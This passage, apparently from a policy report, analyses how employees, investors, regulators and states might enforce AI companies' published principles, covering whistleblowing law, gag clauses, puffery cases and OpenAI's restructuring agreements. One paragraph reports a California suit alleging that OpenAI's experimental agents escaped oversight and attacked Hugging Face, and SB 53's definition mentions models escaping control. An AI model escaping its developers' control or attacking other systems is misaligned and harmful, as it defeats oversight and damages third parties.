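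Google's HR department then called him to meetings. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports his case, says the meetings left him with the strong impression that the company discouraged any criticism of the changed principles and any message linking Google UK to the war in Gaza. He distributed more flyers and posters, and lost his job soon afterwards.

The engineer says Google dismissed him for speaking out. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. Its spokesperson has said that his account is inaccurate, without giving details. Foxglove says he was dismissed in October 2025, while Computer Weekly and NDTV say it was September. The month could matter, because a worker normally has three months to bring a claim.

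He is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment (bad treatment because of a protected disclosure). The unfair dismissal claim fails if the tribunal finds that he resigned freely, but he could argue that Google forced him out through a serious breach of his contract, which British law treats as a dismissal. The whistleblowing claim could survive even if the dismissal claim fails, because pressure in a meeting can count as a detriment even if the worker keeps the job.

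He relies on the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. On this ground he has to show only that Google treated him worse because of a belief that the law protects, not that it broke any law or principle. Tribunals have accepted controversial beliefs as protected before. 11KBW's *Anti-Zionist academic successful in claim for philosophical belief discrimination* reports that David Miller, a professor whom the University of Bristol dismissed in 2021 after comments about Zionism, won his claim. That ruling does not bind other tribunals. English courts also let an employer respond proportionately to an objectionable way of expressing a belief, so Google could say that it objected to the flyers, not to his belief.

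The whistleblowing ground is the closest to a complaint about principles, but it relies on a legal obligation to prevent genocide, not on Google's AI Principles. The engineer alleges that he was alerting colleagues and managers to Google's failure to meet that obligation, which comes from the 1948 Genocide Convention, in which states promise to prevent and punish genocide. Google is not a state, and Israel rejects the accusation of genocide, so his lawyers would struggle to prove that Google had such a duty and breached it.

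The engineer may not need to prove a breach, only that he reasonably believed his information tended to show one. He can cite a July 2025 report, described by Computer Weekly, in which a United Nations special rapporteur accused Israel of genocide. The rapporteur also concluded that companies including Alphabet would have withdrawn "long ago" if they had done proper human rights checks. The report is good evidence that his belief about the facts was reasonable. It is weaker evidence that the duty to prevent genocide falls on a company, and Google's lawyers will probably concentrate on that point.

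A disclosure must convey information, and the flyers' question about a colleague's pay conveys none. Their sentence about military AI is more likely to qualify because it makes a factual claim, and courts have become more willing to find information inside an allegation. Information can count as disclosed even if the readers already knew it.

But disclosures to the employer qualify most easily for protection under the Act, and a flyer addressed to colleagues may not count as one. If it doesn't, he would have to meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to outsiders. His emails and anything he said to HR may therefore help him more than the flyers that drew attention.

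When the case became public in May 2026, Google had not publicly responded to the claim in any detail and the tribunal had made no findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*. The tribunal does not appear to have issued a judgment since.

### When silence permits publication in the EU

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An employee could report that a company had sold a system for a banned practice, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, or had failed to assess the most serious risks of a powerful general-purpose model. But the AI Act does not apply to systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive also excludes national security and much of defence procurement. An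 employee in Dublin who objected to Google's Pentagon deal would need to find a breach outside these exclusions, perhaps in how Google tested the ordinary version of Gemini.

EU consumer law links a broken promise to a breach of the law more directly. It can treat a company's failure to follow a code of conduct as a misleading practice, and the whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of consumer law. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, the company must have told consumers that it is bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. Google's 2018 list of excluded applications might have been firm enough, though lawyers could dispute whether one company's own principles count as a "code of conduct". The 2025 text is almost certainly not firm enough, because it promises "appropriate" oversight.

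Under the directive, an employee whose employer has not responded to a report may go public only if they have also reported to a public authority and the authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.

Suppose an employee complained on 1 April 2026, the day Turner sent Hassabis the proposal for contract terms and a review body. The company would have had until early July to reply, and the authority until at least October. An employee who went straight to the authority could have published in July, more than two months after Google signed on 27 April.

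The directive allows an employee to publish immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A military's existing use of unreliable software to choose targets could plausibly meet that test, but the employee wouldn't know whether a court agreed until after publishing.

The EU rules are more favourable to staff on the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report.

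### The American patchwork

The United States has no general whistleblowing law for private companies, so an employee has to find a statute that fits the complaint.

Securities law covers deception of investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act offers rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases, but it protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. A former Google employee complained to the SEC about the help Google gave an Israeli military contractor. An employee who writes only that a deal is wrong, or that it departs from the AI principles, has not reported fraud.

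A less familiar statute protects the staff of Pentagon contractors. It covers reports of lawbreaking related to a Pentagon contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees can report to members of Congress, an inspector general or their company's misconduct investigators. The statute suits an engineer who thinks a model is too unreliable for its intended job. It is less useful to staff who object to surveillance that the Pentagon's lawyers have approved, and it excludes many disclosures about the intelligence agencies. It is also debatable whether the statute covers the flexible "other transaction" agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

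California's SB 53 protects only certain safety staff, which leaves out most of the people who signed letters against the Pentagon deal. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is "catastrophic" only if the incident would involve a high toll of deaths or damage and the model would also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

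An autonomous weapon that killed a crowd of civilians might meet the last condition. The law's exclusion for lawful federal activity does not mention foreign governments, so in theory a safety researcher could make a protected report about a sale to another country's military. But the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the sale created a danger on this scale, and killing that the laws of war permit is not normally murder.

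Breaches of a safety framework are easier to report. A researcher who says that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, or made a materially misleading statement about following it, is reporting illegal conduct. Staff outside the safety teams may be able to report the same things under California's older and broader whistleblowing law, which covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a statute.

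Employers must give staff written notice of their SB 53 rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. The attorney general may pass employees' reports on to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. These could include reports about a federal customer, which is a reason for staff to consider this possibility before filing one.

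Labour law protects employees who act together, with or without a union, to improve their pay and working conditions. A demand that Google cancel a contract because of how the customer will use the technology is at the edge of that protection or beyond it. Employees are much safer demanding that Google stop assigning people to military work against their conscience, because that concerns working conditions. The law doesn't protect supervisors or managers, so it probably doesn't cover most of the 20 directors and vice presidents who signed the 2026 letter to Pichai.

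Google employees who opposed Project Nimbus, the contract with Israel, have had mixed results under these laws. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager, said that soon after she campaigned against the contract, Google gave her 17 days to move to São Paulo or lose her job. Fortune (2022) reported that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on collective action, investigated and dismissed her case. Google said it had found no retaliation. A separate charge over the 2024 dismissals was still open in September 2025, according to HR Dive.

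Some of the protesters have got further with discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let former employees continue with a retaliation claim under the Civil Rights Act, though she dismissed their claims under state law. They allege that Google fired them for protesting about its business with Israel and about discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim workers. The Act applies because they protested about discrimination. It does not deal with military contracts as such.

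Federal law forbids retaliation for the complaint about racial harassment that Skaf, a former Google employee, made to the company, but it has no similar rule for her earlier question about Google's AI Principles. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduces the judge's summary of her allegations. In 2021 she questioned whether Nimbus complied with the principles, which then still banned weapons. Google "informally flagged" her but did not reprimand her. In March 2024 she complained about racial and ethnic harassment, and she alleges that managers immediately abandoned talks about a transfer that could have led to promotion. She later helped plan a sit-in, and her employment ended the day after it. In July 2026 the judge allowed part of her lawsuit to proceed and dismissed the rest.

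Congress could fill part of the gap by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill appears to have gone no further than committee. It would protect staff and contractors who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill would cover many more people than SB 53 does, but an employee whose only complaint was a broken principle would still have to present it as a report of a legal violation or of a failure to respond to such a danger.

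Legislators could add breaches of published commitments to the list. This would help where only insiders can see a breach. But companies might respond by publishing fewer or vaguer commitments, and tribunals would have to decide what phrases like "substantially outweigh" require. A rule covering only definite prohibitions would avoid some of these problems, though Google could still have escaped it by deleting its bans.

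### Clauses that forbid criticism

Some staff have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality clause, it covers criticism that reveals no secrets.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said those shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

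Google DeepMind put its clause in the employment contract. Many London staff had to sign it to get the job, and it binds them for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two researchers resigned over military work in October 2026, which prompted colleagues to check their own contracts. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), citing The Washington Post's coverage, reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

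In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reports. Google has also dropped the restriction from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A spokesperson said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility.

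The Employment Rights Act makes such a clause void only to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. An engineer may still report a crime or a danger if the report meets the Act's other conditions. But a statement that a deal breaks Google's AI principles is usually not a protected disclosure, so the Act does not stop the clause from banning it. Other legal doctrines might make a lifelong ban unenforceable, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out whether they do.

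A clause can deter people even if nobody enforces it. One DeepMind employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Liguori, the research engineer who left in October, had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but told openDemocracy that "being sued by Google is different". A lawsuit that Google would probably lose could still leave a former employee with months of worry and large legal bills.

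Evidence from noncompete clauses, which forbid workers to join a competitor, supports this. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, studied about 11,500 American workers and found that those with such clauses changed jobs less often, even in states whose courts won't enforce them. People who have signed these clauses may differ from others in ways that also keep them in their jobs, but many cited the clause itself as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers' beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit also helped predict whether they turned offers down.

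By that logic, Google's assurance should help, because it makes a lawsuit seem less likely to staff. But it covers criticism made after someone leaves, so it does little for an employee who wants to speak out and keep their job. The clause also remains in the old contracts, and new managers might decide to enforce it. An English court might hold Google to the assurance if a former employee had relied on it, although a company can sometimes withdraw such an assurance by giving reasonable notice. Google could settle the matter at almost no cost by sending a short signed release to everyone with the old contract.

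### What classified work adds

Secrecy laws apply even to an employee who has found wrongdoing that whistleblowing law covers and has no gag clause. In Britain, a disclosure is not protected if making it is an offence, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises many disclosures about defence and intelligence. The EU whistleblowing directive does not change the rules on classified information. In the United States, someone who gives classified information to a journalist can go to prison, even if the information reveals serious wrongdoing.

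An employee with clearance can still report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. These officials can read the evidence, and some can investigate the customer as well as the supplier. But their job is to check whether the government has obeyed the law, not whether a company has kept its principles. Reports made this way also don't reach the colleagues and members of the public to whom the company made its promise.

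Most of the staff who objected to Google's deal had probably never seen anything classified, and the few people who knew how officers used the model could not tell them. Without evidence of how it was used, the objectors could hardly form a reasonable belief that anyone had broken the law.

The contract may be less secret than the work done under it. The Intercept obtained parts of OpenAI's classified agreement by suing the government, which suggests that much of such a document is not classified. An employee who discussed a deal's terms might therefore breach a duty of confidence to the employer, and risk dismissal or a lawsuit, without committing a crime. Employees need to know which kind of secret they hold before they speak, and they can safely ask a lawyer. Under the Employment Rights Act, a disclosure made while getting legal advice needs no further justification, as long as its subject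 is on the Act's list and making it is not itself an offence.

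## Who can take a company to court over a broken principle

Whistleblowing law doesn't settle whether a deal broke a principle, and no court rules on that question alone. Someone who wants a ruling must also show that the broken promise wronged them in a way the law recognises. The people whom a military watches or targets with the AI usually can't show this, because they didn't buy or invest in anything in reliance on the promise.

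| Claimant | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | A false statement that mattered to investors, a guilty state of mind, and a loss it caused | Courts treat most ethical statements as too vague | Damages |
| Consumer-protection authority | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices | A promise about military customers may not affect what consumers buy | Corrections, refunds and, in many states, penalties |
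| Shareholder suing on the company's behalf | Bad faith by directors | The deal is usually lawful | Damages paid to the company |
| Attorney general supervising a charity | A departure from the charity's mission or from agreed conditions | Few AI companies answer to a charity | Compliance, and sometimes new directors |
| Employee | A definite promise that formed part of the job | Principles seldom mention employment | Damages |

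### Investors and puffery

Companies repeat their principles to investors, so an investor might sue for securities fraud when a company breaks one, and the damages can be large. But the investor has to show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement with a wrongful state of mind. The investor must also have relied on the statement when trading shares and lost money because of it. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell.

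Most suits over ethical promises fail because courts find the promises immaterial. They treat them as puffery, meaning statements too vague or aspirational for anyone to rely on.

The leading case in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2017. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its code of conduct, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by publishing the code and promoting its ethical standards while Hurd was breaking them. The court rejected this argument, calling such a code "inherently aspirational" because it sets out how people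 ought to behave and does not assert that they all do. The judges reasoned that the fund's theory would turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code of ethics into securities fraud.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view two years later. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules of Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Cigna then received more than 75 notices of infractions, and the regulator barred it from enrolling new Medicare patients. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2019) described the company's code of ethics as "a textbook example of 'puffery'". He also found the statements about procedures too generic for investors to rely on, and noted that Cigna had accompanied them with warnings that the rules were complicated.

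Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel manufacturer. Jinkosolar had told investors that it had installed pollution-control equipment, that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and that it had received no penalties. Those statements were detailed enough for an investor to rely on, so the claim against Jinkosolar survived.

Google's 2018 ban on weapons falls somewhere between the two. "Will not design or deploy" is much more definite than a declaration of integrity, but it states an intention, and a promise is fraudulent only if the company didn't mean it when it made it. An investor would have a stronger case if Google had falsely stated a present fact, for example that it reviews every sensitive deal against its principles.

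Codes of conduct can still lead to liability. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* reports a later ruling that *Singh* did not give them blanket protection. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen cite the jeweller Signet, which paid $240 million to settle a securities case after courts had allowed claims based partly on its code. Signet had said that it made employment decisions solely on merit, and the word "solely" made this a factual claim rather than an aspiration. Women alleged that managers demanded sexual favours.

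In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet over quarterly reports saying that its risks had not materially changed, although Google had discovered a flaw exposing users' data on its social network, Google+. But it rejected the claims based on Google's general statements about privacy. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

### The complaint about drone video

A former Google employee made an argument of this kind in a complaint filed with the SEC in August 2025. The complaint alleges that Google broke its own bans on weapons and certain surveillance when its cloud staff answered the support request about aerial video in July 2024. The bans were still in force then and had appeared in Google's federal filings, and the complaint alleges that Google misled investors and regulators by breaking them. According to The Washington Post, the name on the request matches that of an employee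 of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor.

The documents show that Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and that the CloudEx employee eventually said the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the work to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for the link.

Google replies that less than a couple of hundred dollars a month buys no "meaningful" use of AI. This is a weak answer about the principle, because the 2018 text had no exemption for small customers and a small budget can pay for a fair amount of video analysis. The Washington Post found that object tracking on Google's video service was free for the first 1,000 minutes and then cost 15 cents a minute. At that rate, $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage a month. This comparison is rough because the request concerned Gemini, which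 may be priced differently.

It is a much better answer to a charge of securities fraud. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, and few investors would have sold their shares over one support ticket. The complainant could reply that the ticket matters for what it reveals about Google's controls, and that a scandal over Gaza could cost far more than the account earned. But one exchange with a help desk doesn't show that the people who wrote Google's filings knew the filings were false. The exchange also came after many of those filings, and investors who sued privately would have to identify a fall in the share price that the disclosure caused.

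The SEC would have an easier case than a private investor, because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. It can also demand documents and testimony, then seek penalties or a court order. Anyone can file a complaint, but the SEC doesn't publish complaints or have to investigate them, so the former employee can't make it rule on whether Google broke its principles. The agency declined to comment on the complaint and does not appear to have brought a case. It normally has five years to seek penalties, so it would have until mid-2029 for a statement made in July 2024.

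### Consumers, regulators and competitors

The FTC does not need to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. Consumers cannot sue under the Act. For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with penalties if the company disobeys. By contrast, many state laws let consumers sue, and many let an attorney general seek penalties for a first violation.

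State attorneys general used those laws against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). According to State AG Report, Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks to children and other users, and it wants the company to compensate users and surrender profits.

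Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers (Kampmark, *Defective Products*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The company can also argue that "safe" is puffery when it describes a product that answers questions on every subject. That defence is harder to make for "appropriate for teenagers", which a parent may well rely on. The sums at stake may be large, as Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

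California's suit of November 2026 comes closer to a case about a broken safety principle, because it concerns how OpenAI behaves inside its own laboratory. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI instead missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so the state could still win on it if the court finds the assurances too vague.

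None of these cases is about whom OpenAI sells to. The Pentagon could hardly claim it was deceived about a contract it negotiated, and a business customer would normally rely on its own contract. The deception theory applies to a military deal only if ordinary customers chose the product partly because of the promise.

In the late 1990s, Nike publicly defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and a California activist, Marc Kasky, sued it for false advertising. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, which the state could regulate, and Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year. California voters later restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property. But the state's courts accept that someone who bought a product because of a false label has lost money, even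 if the product works perfectly.

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement offers a plausible example. Users were boycotting ChatGPT when the company published a post setting out its red lines, so some customers evidently cared about the deal, and some may have stayed because of the post. If the contract allowed a use that the post ruled out, an attorney general could argue that OpenAI had deceived its customers. The state would first have to obtain the contract, and the federal government could fight the release of classified parts. Even if the state won completely, a state court could order penalties and a correction but could not cancel a federal contract.

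A competitor might also sue. The Lanham Act, a federal law, covers false advertising claims about a company's "commercial activities", and a rival that lost sales because of them can seek damages. Anthropic, which gave up Pentagon business to keep its limits, would be the obvious candidate to sue if another developer falsely advertised the same limits. It would have to prove that customers chose the other product because of the false claim.

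### Shareholders and directors

An Alphabet shareholder who dislikes a deal can propose a resolution for the annual meeting, such as one asking for a report on military uses of Google's AI. Such resolutions are normally advisory, so the board can ignore one that passes. Few could pass without the founders' support, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a little over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A resolution can still force the board to give its reasons in the proxy statement, and the vote shows how many outside investors are unhappy.

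Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under Delaware law, they have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring important risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings from such a system. Carelessness isn't enough. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people.

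That duty mainly concerns obeying the law. If Google's directors approve a lawful military contract after hearing that it conflicts with the AI Principles, they have made a business decision, which courts rarely second-guess. Staff complaints would count as warnings only if they pointed to illegality or some other grave danger to the company.

Such a suit can change how a company works if the law has plausibly been broken. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for it, to settle shareholders' claims that its directors had exposed it to antitrust liability. A similar settlement over AI could pay for the independent review that Google's staff wanted. But shareholders would have little to bargain with unless they could credibly allege that the law had been broken.

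### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters include a public purpose. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares.

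To bring a claim against a listed company, shareholders must together hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Once Anthropic is listed, a few employees could probably pool enough stock to bring a claim about a deal. They would probably still lose, because directors meet their legal duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Many sensible people support selling AI to the military, so a court would probably accept a decision to do so. The same rule would protect directors who turned down a profitable contract because of the company's mission.

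### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a charity, and US states supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". This gives the public a representative against OpenAI that it lacks against Google or Anthropic.

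The attorneys general of Delaware and California used that position when OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025. OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit from control. The two officials agreed not to object to a revised plan on these conditions, among others:

| Condition | What it adds to a voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them | Investors can't choose the board |
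| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Directors may not weigh profit against safety |
| The Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can halt releases | It can act even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release |
| The committee's chair may not sit on the operating company's board | The chair owes no duty to investors |
| OpenAI gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the operating company's mission | The state can go to court before the change happens |

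The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names the court that will hear disputes and bars either side from ending the agreement alone. It also lets the state hire experts, at OpenAI's expense, to examine the changes that require notice. OpenAI's published red lines have none of these features.

California's agreement does not define "safety and security", and whether the conditions apply to a dispute about a customer depends partly on what that phrase means. An attorney general could argue that it covers an AI system that selects targets, while OpenAI could reply that it refers to defects in the model and not to a government's lawful use of it.

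The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, may offer another basis for a lawsuit. In it, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and mass surveillance could do both. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the operating company has committed to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's agreement only requires the company to publish the Charter, but describes it as containing the principles the company "will use". A court might treat that wording as a promise to follow the principles, but they are so broad that OpenAI would have a reasonable defence of almost any deal.

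Only the attorneys general can enforce these conditions, and they may choose not to. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Both attorneys general have said they will watch OpenAI. Delaware's said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, which names the nonprofit as a defendant, suggests that they meant it, although the suit relies on consumer and nuisance law.

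### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued as a donor to enforce its mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion (The Decoder, 2026; SiliconANGLE, 2026; the sources differ on the total). OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no conditions.

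The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict the same day. The time limit for suing was three years. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

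The deadline for suing can make it hard to enforce a principle that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over several years and announced many of the steps. A claimant who sues after an early step may have too little evidence of a breach, but waiting until the breach is obvious may mean missing the deadline. Timing was a close enough question before trial that the judge refused to dismiss the case over it, according to the Daily Journal. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the state could still raise some of the questions that the jury never reached.

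### Why staff cannot sue on a principle

Researchers who joined DeepMind because of its position on weapons had a more personal stake in Google's principles than most shareholders did. But an employee who sues for breach of contract has to show that the principle was a term of the contract, and published principles rarely are.

American courts sometimes enforce promises in a staff handbook, but the promise has to be definite, and it usually concerns the employee's own treatment, such as a right to a hearing before dismissal. A pledge such as "We will not build weapons" is a public statement about what the company will sell, and it gives no particular employee a benefit. Handbooks also commonly state that they create no contract and that the employer may change them. English courts similarly ask whether both sides meant a policy to bind them and whether its wording is suitable for a contract.

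An employee could instead allege deception at the time of hiring. California lets people claim double damages if an employer persuaded them to move for a job by knowingly misrepresenting the kind of work. An engineer in Toronto would have a respectable claim if a recruiter persuaded them to move to California by saying the team there did no military work, while knowing it was about to start some. The claim would fail if the company meant the promise when it made it and changed its mind later, which is presumably how Google would describe its February 2025 decision.

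Staff may also have a claim under English law, which bars employers from behaving, without good reason, in a way likely to destroy the trust between them and their staff. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that former employees of BCCI, a bank that had been run corruptly, could claim for the damage to their job prospects. A researcher could argue that a company also destroys that trust if it recruits people on an ethical promise and then secretly breaks it. But BCCI's business was dishonest, which is very different from selling AI to an allied government under a lawful contract.

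The former DeepMind engineer suing Google does not argue that the principles are a contract, judging by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of his claims. Even an employee who won a contract claim would normally receive money, because courts rarely order a company to run its business according to a staff member's contract.

### Why vague promises are safer

Under nearly all these laws, a company reduces its legal risk by promising less. An investor or an attorney general could compare Google's conduct with a sentence in its 2018 text, but the 2025 text leaves them very little to compare it with. Nothing public shows that Google changed the text for this reason, though the change still reduces its risk.

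The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2019) noticed the incentive long before the dispute over Gemini, observing that the *Singh* ruling "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to describe their compliance policies. The safe description is cautious and general, and says a lot about how hard the subject is. Cigna had already moved in that direction in its annual report for 2014, which left out the previous year's statement that the company had "established policies and procedures" and expanded the passage on regulatory uncertainty.

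A company can face even less legal risk if it says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. For example, a company that has never published a position on weapons has told investors nothing that a weapons contract could contradict.

Courts have a good reason to tolerate vague promises. If every lapse from a code of ethics led to a lawsuit, companies would publish vaguer codes or none, and staff would lose a text they can quote to management. But this tolerance also puts more careful companies at a disadvantage. A rival that promises "appropriate oversight" gives a plaintiff almost no evidence, but a developer that publishes thresholds, names the person responsible and says "we will not" has supplied much of the case against it.

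Companies face some commercial pressure to make their principles enforceable, because customers and recruits have more reason to believe a promise that would be expensive to break. That pressure matters most to a company whose reputation depends on safety, and least to one seeking a large government contract. Fortune (2026) reported Turner's complaint that the Pentagon deal contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and in the Ninth Circuit a company can defend itself by arguing that its language was aspirational.

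## Voluntary commitments compared with statutory duties

Companies may keep voluntary commitments even when they have little to fear from the courts. The White House commitments of 2023 allow a rough check of this, because 16 companies eventually made the same eight promises and researchers scored every company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers outsiders a reward for finding flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described.

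The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the top six, each scoring at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

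Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published, and just one of the eight commitments requires public reporting. Some low scores may therefore reflect secrecy, which companies have good reason to maintain about their defences against theft. Others may be low because some signatories develop few models of their own. The scores can also overstate what companies do, because a token effort may receive the same point as a serious one. The study also cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without the pledge.

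None of the 30 indicators concerns whom a company sells to. The closest one covers whether a company reports "domains of inappropriate use", so a company could score 100% and still sell its model to a military for any lawful use.

Developers' record on the 2024 Seoul commitments looks no better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws and pledges, cites a tracker run by the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The tracker gives Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The grades come from a campaigning critic, but they are consistent with the White House scores.

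Regulated companies have to do more than publish evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six ways of governing AI and gives US regulation of AI medical devices its top mark for accountability. The regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, outside committees can question it, and the regulator can order a recall. However, one analyst assigned all the ratings, and most of these devices do a narrow job, which makes them much easier to judge than a general-purpose model.

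### OpenAI's training pause

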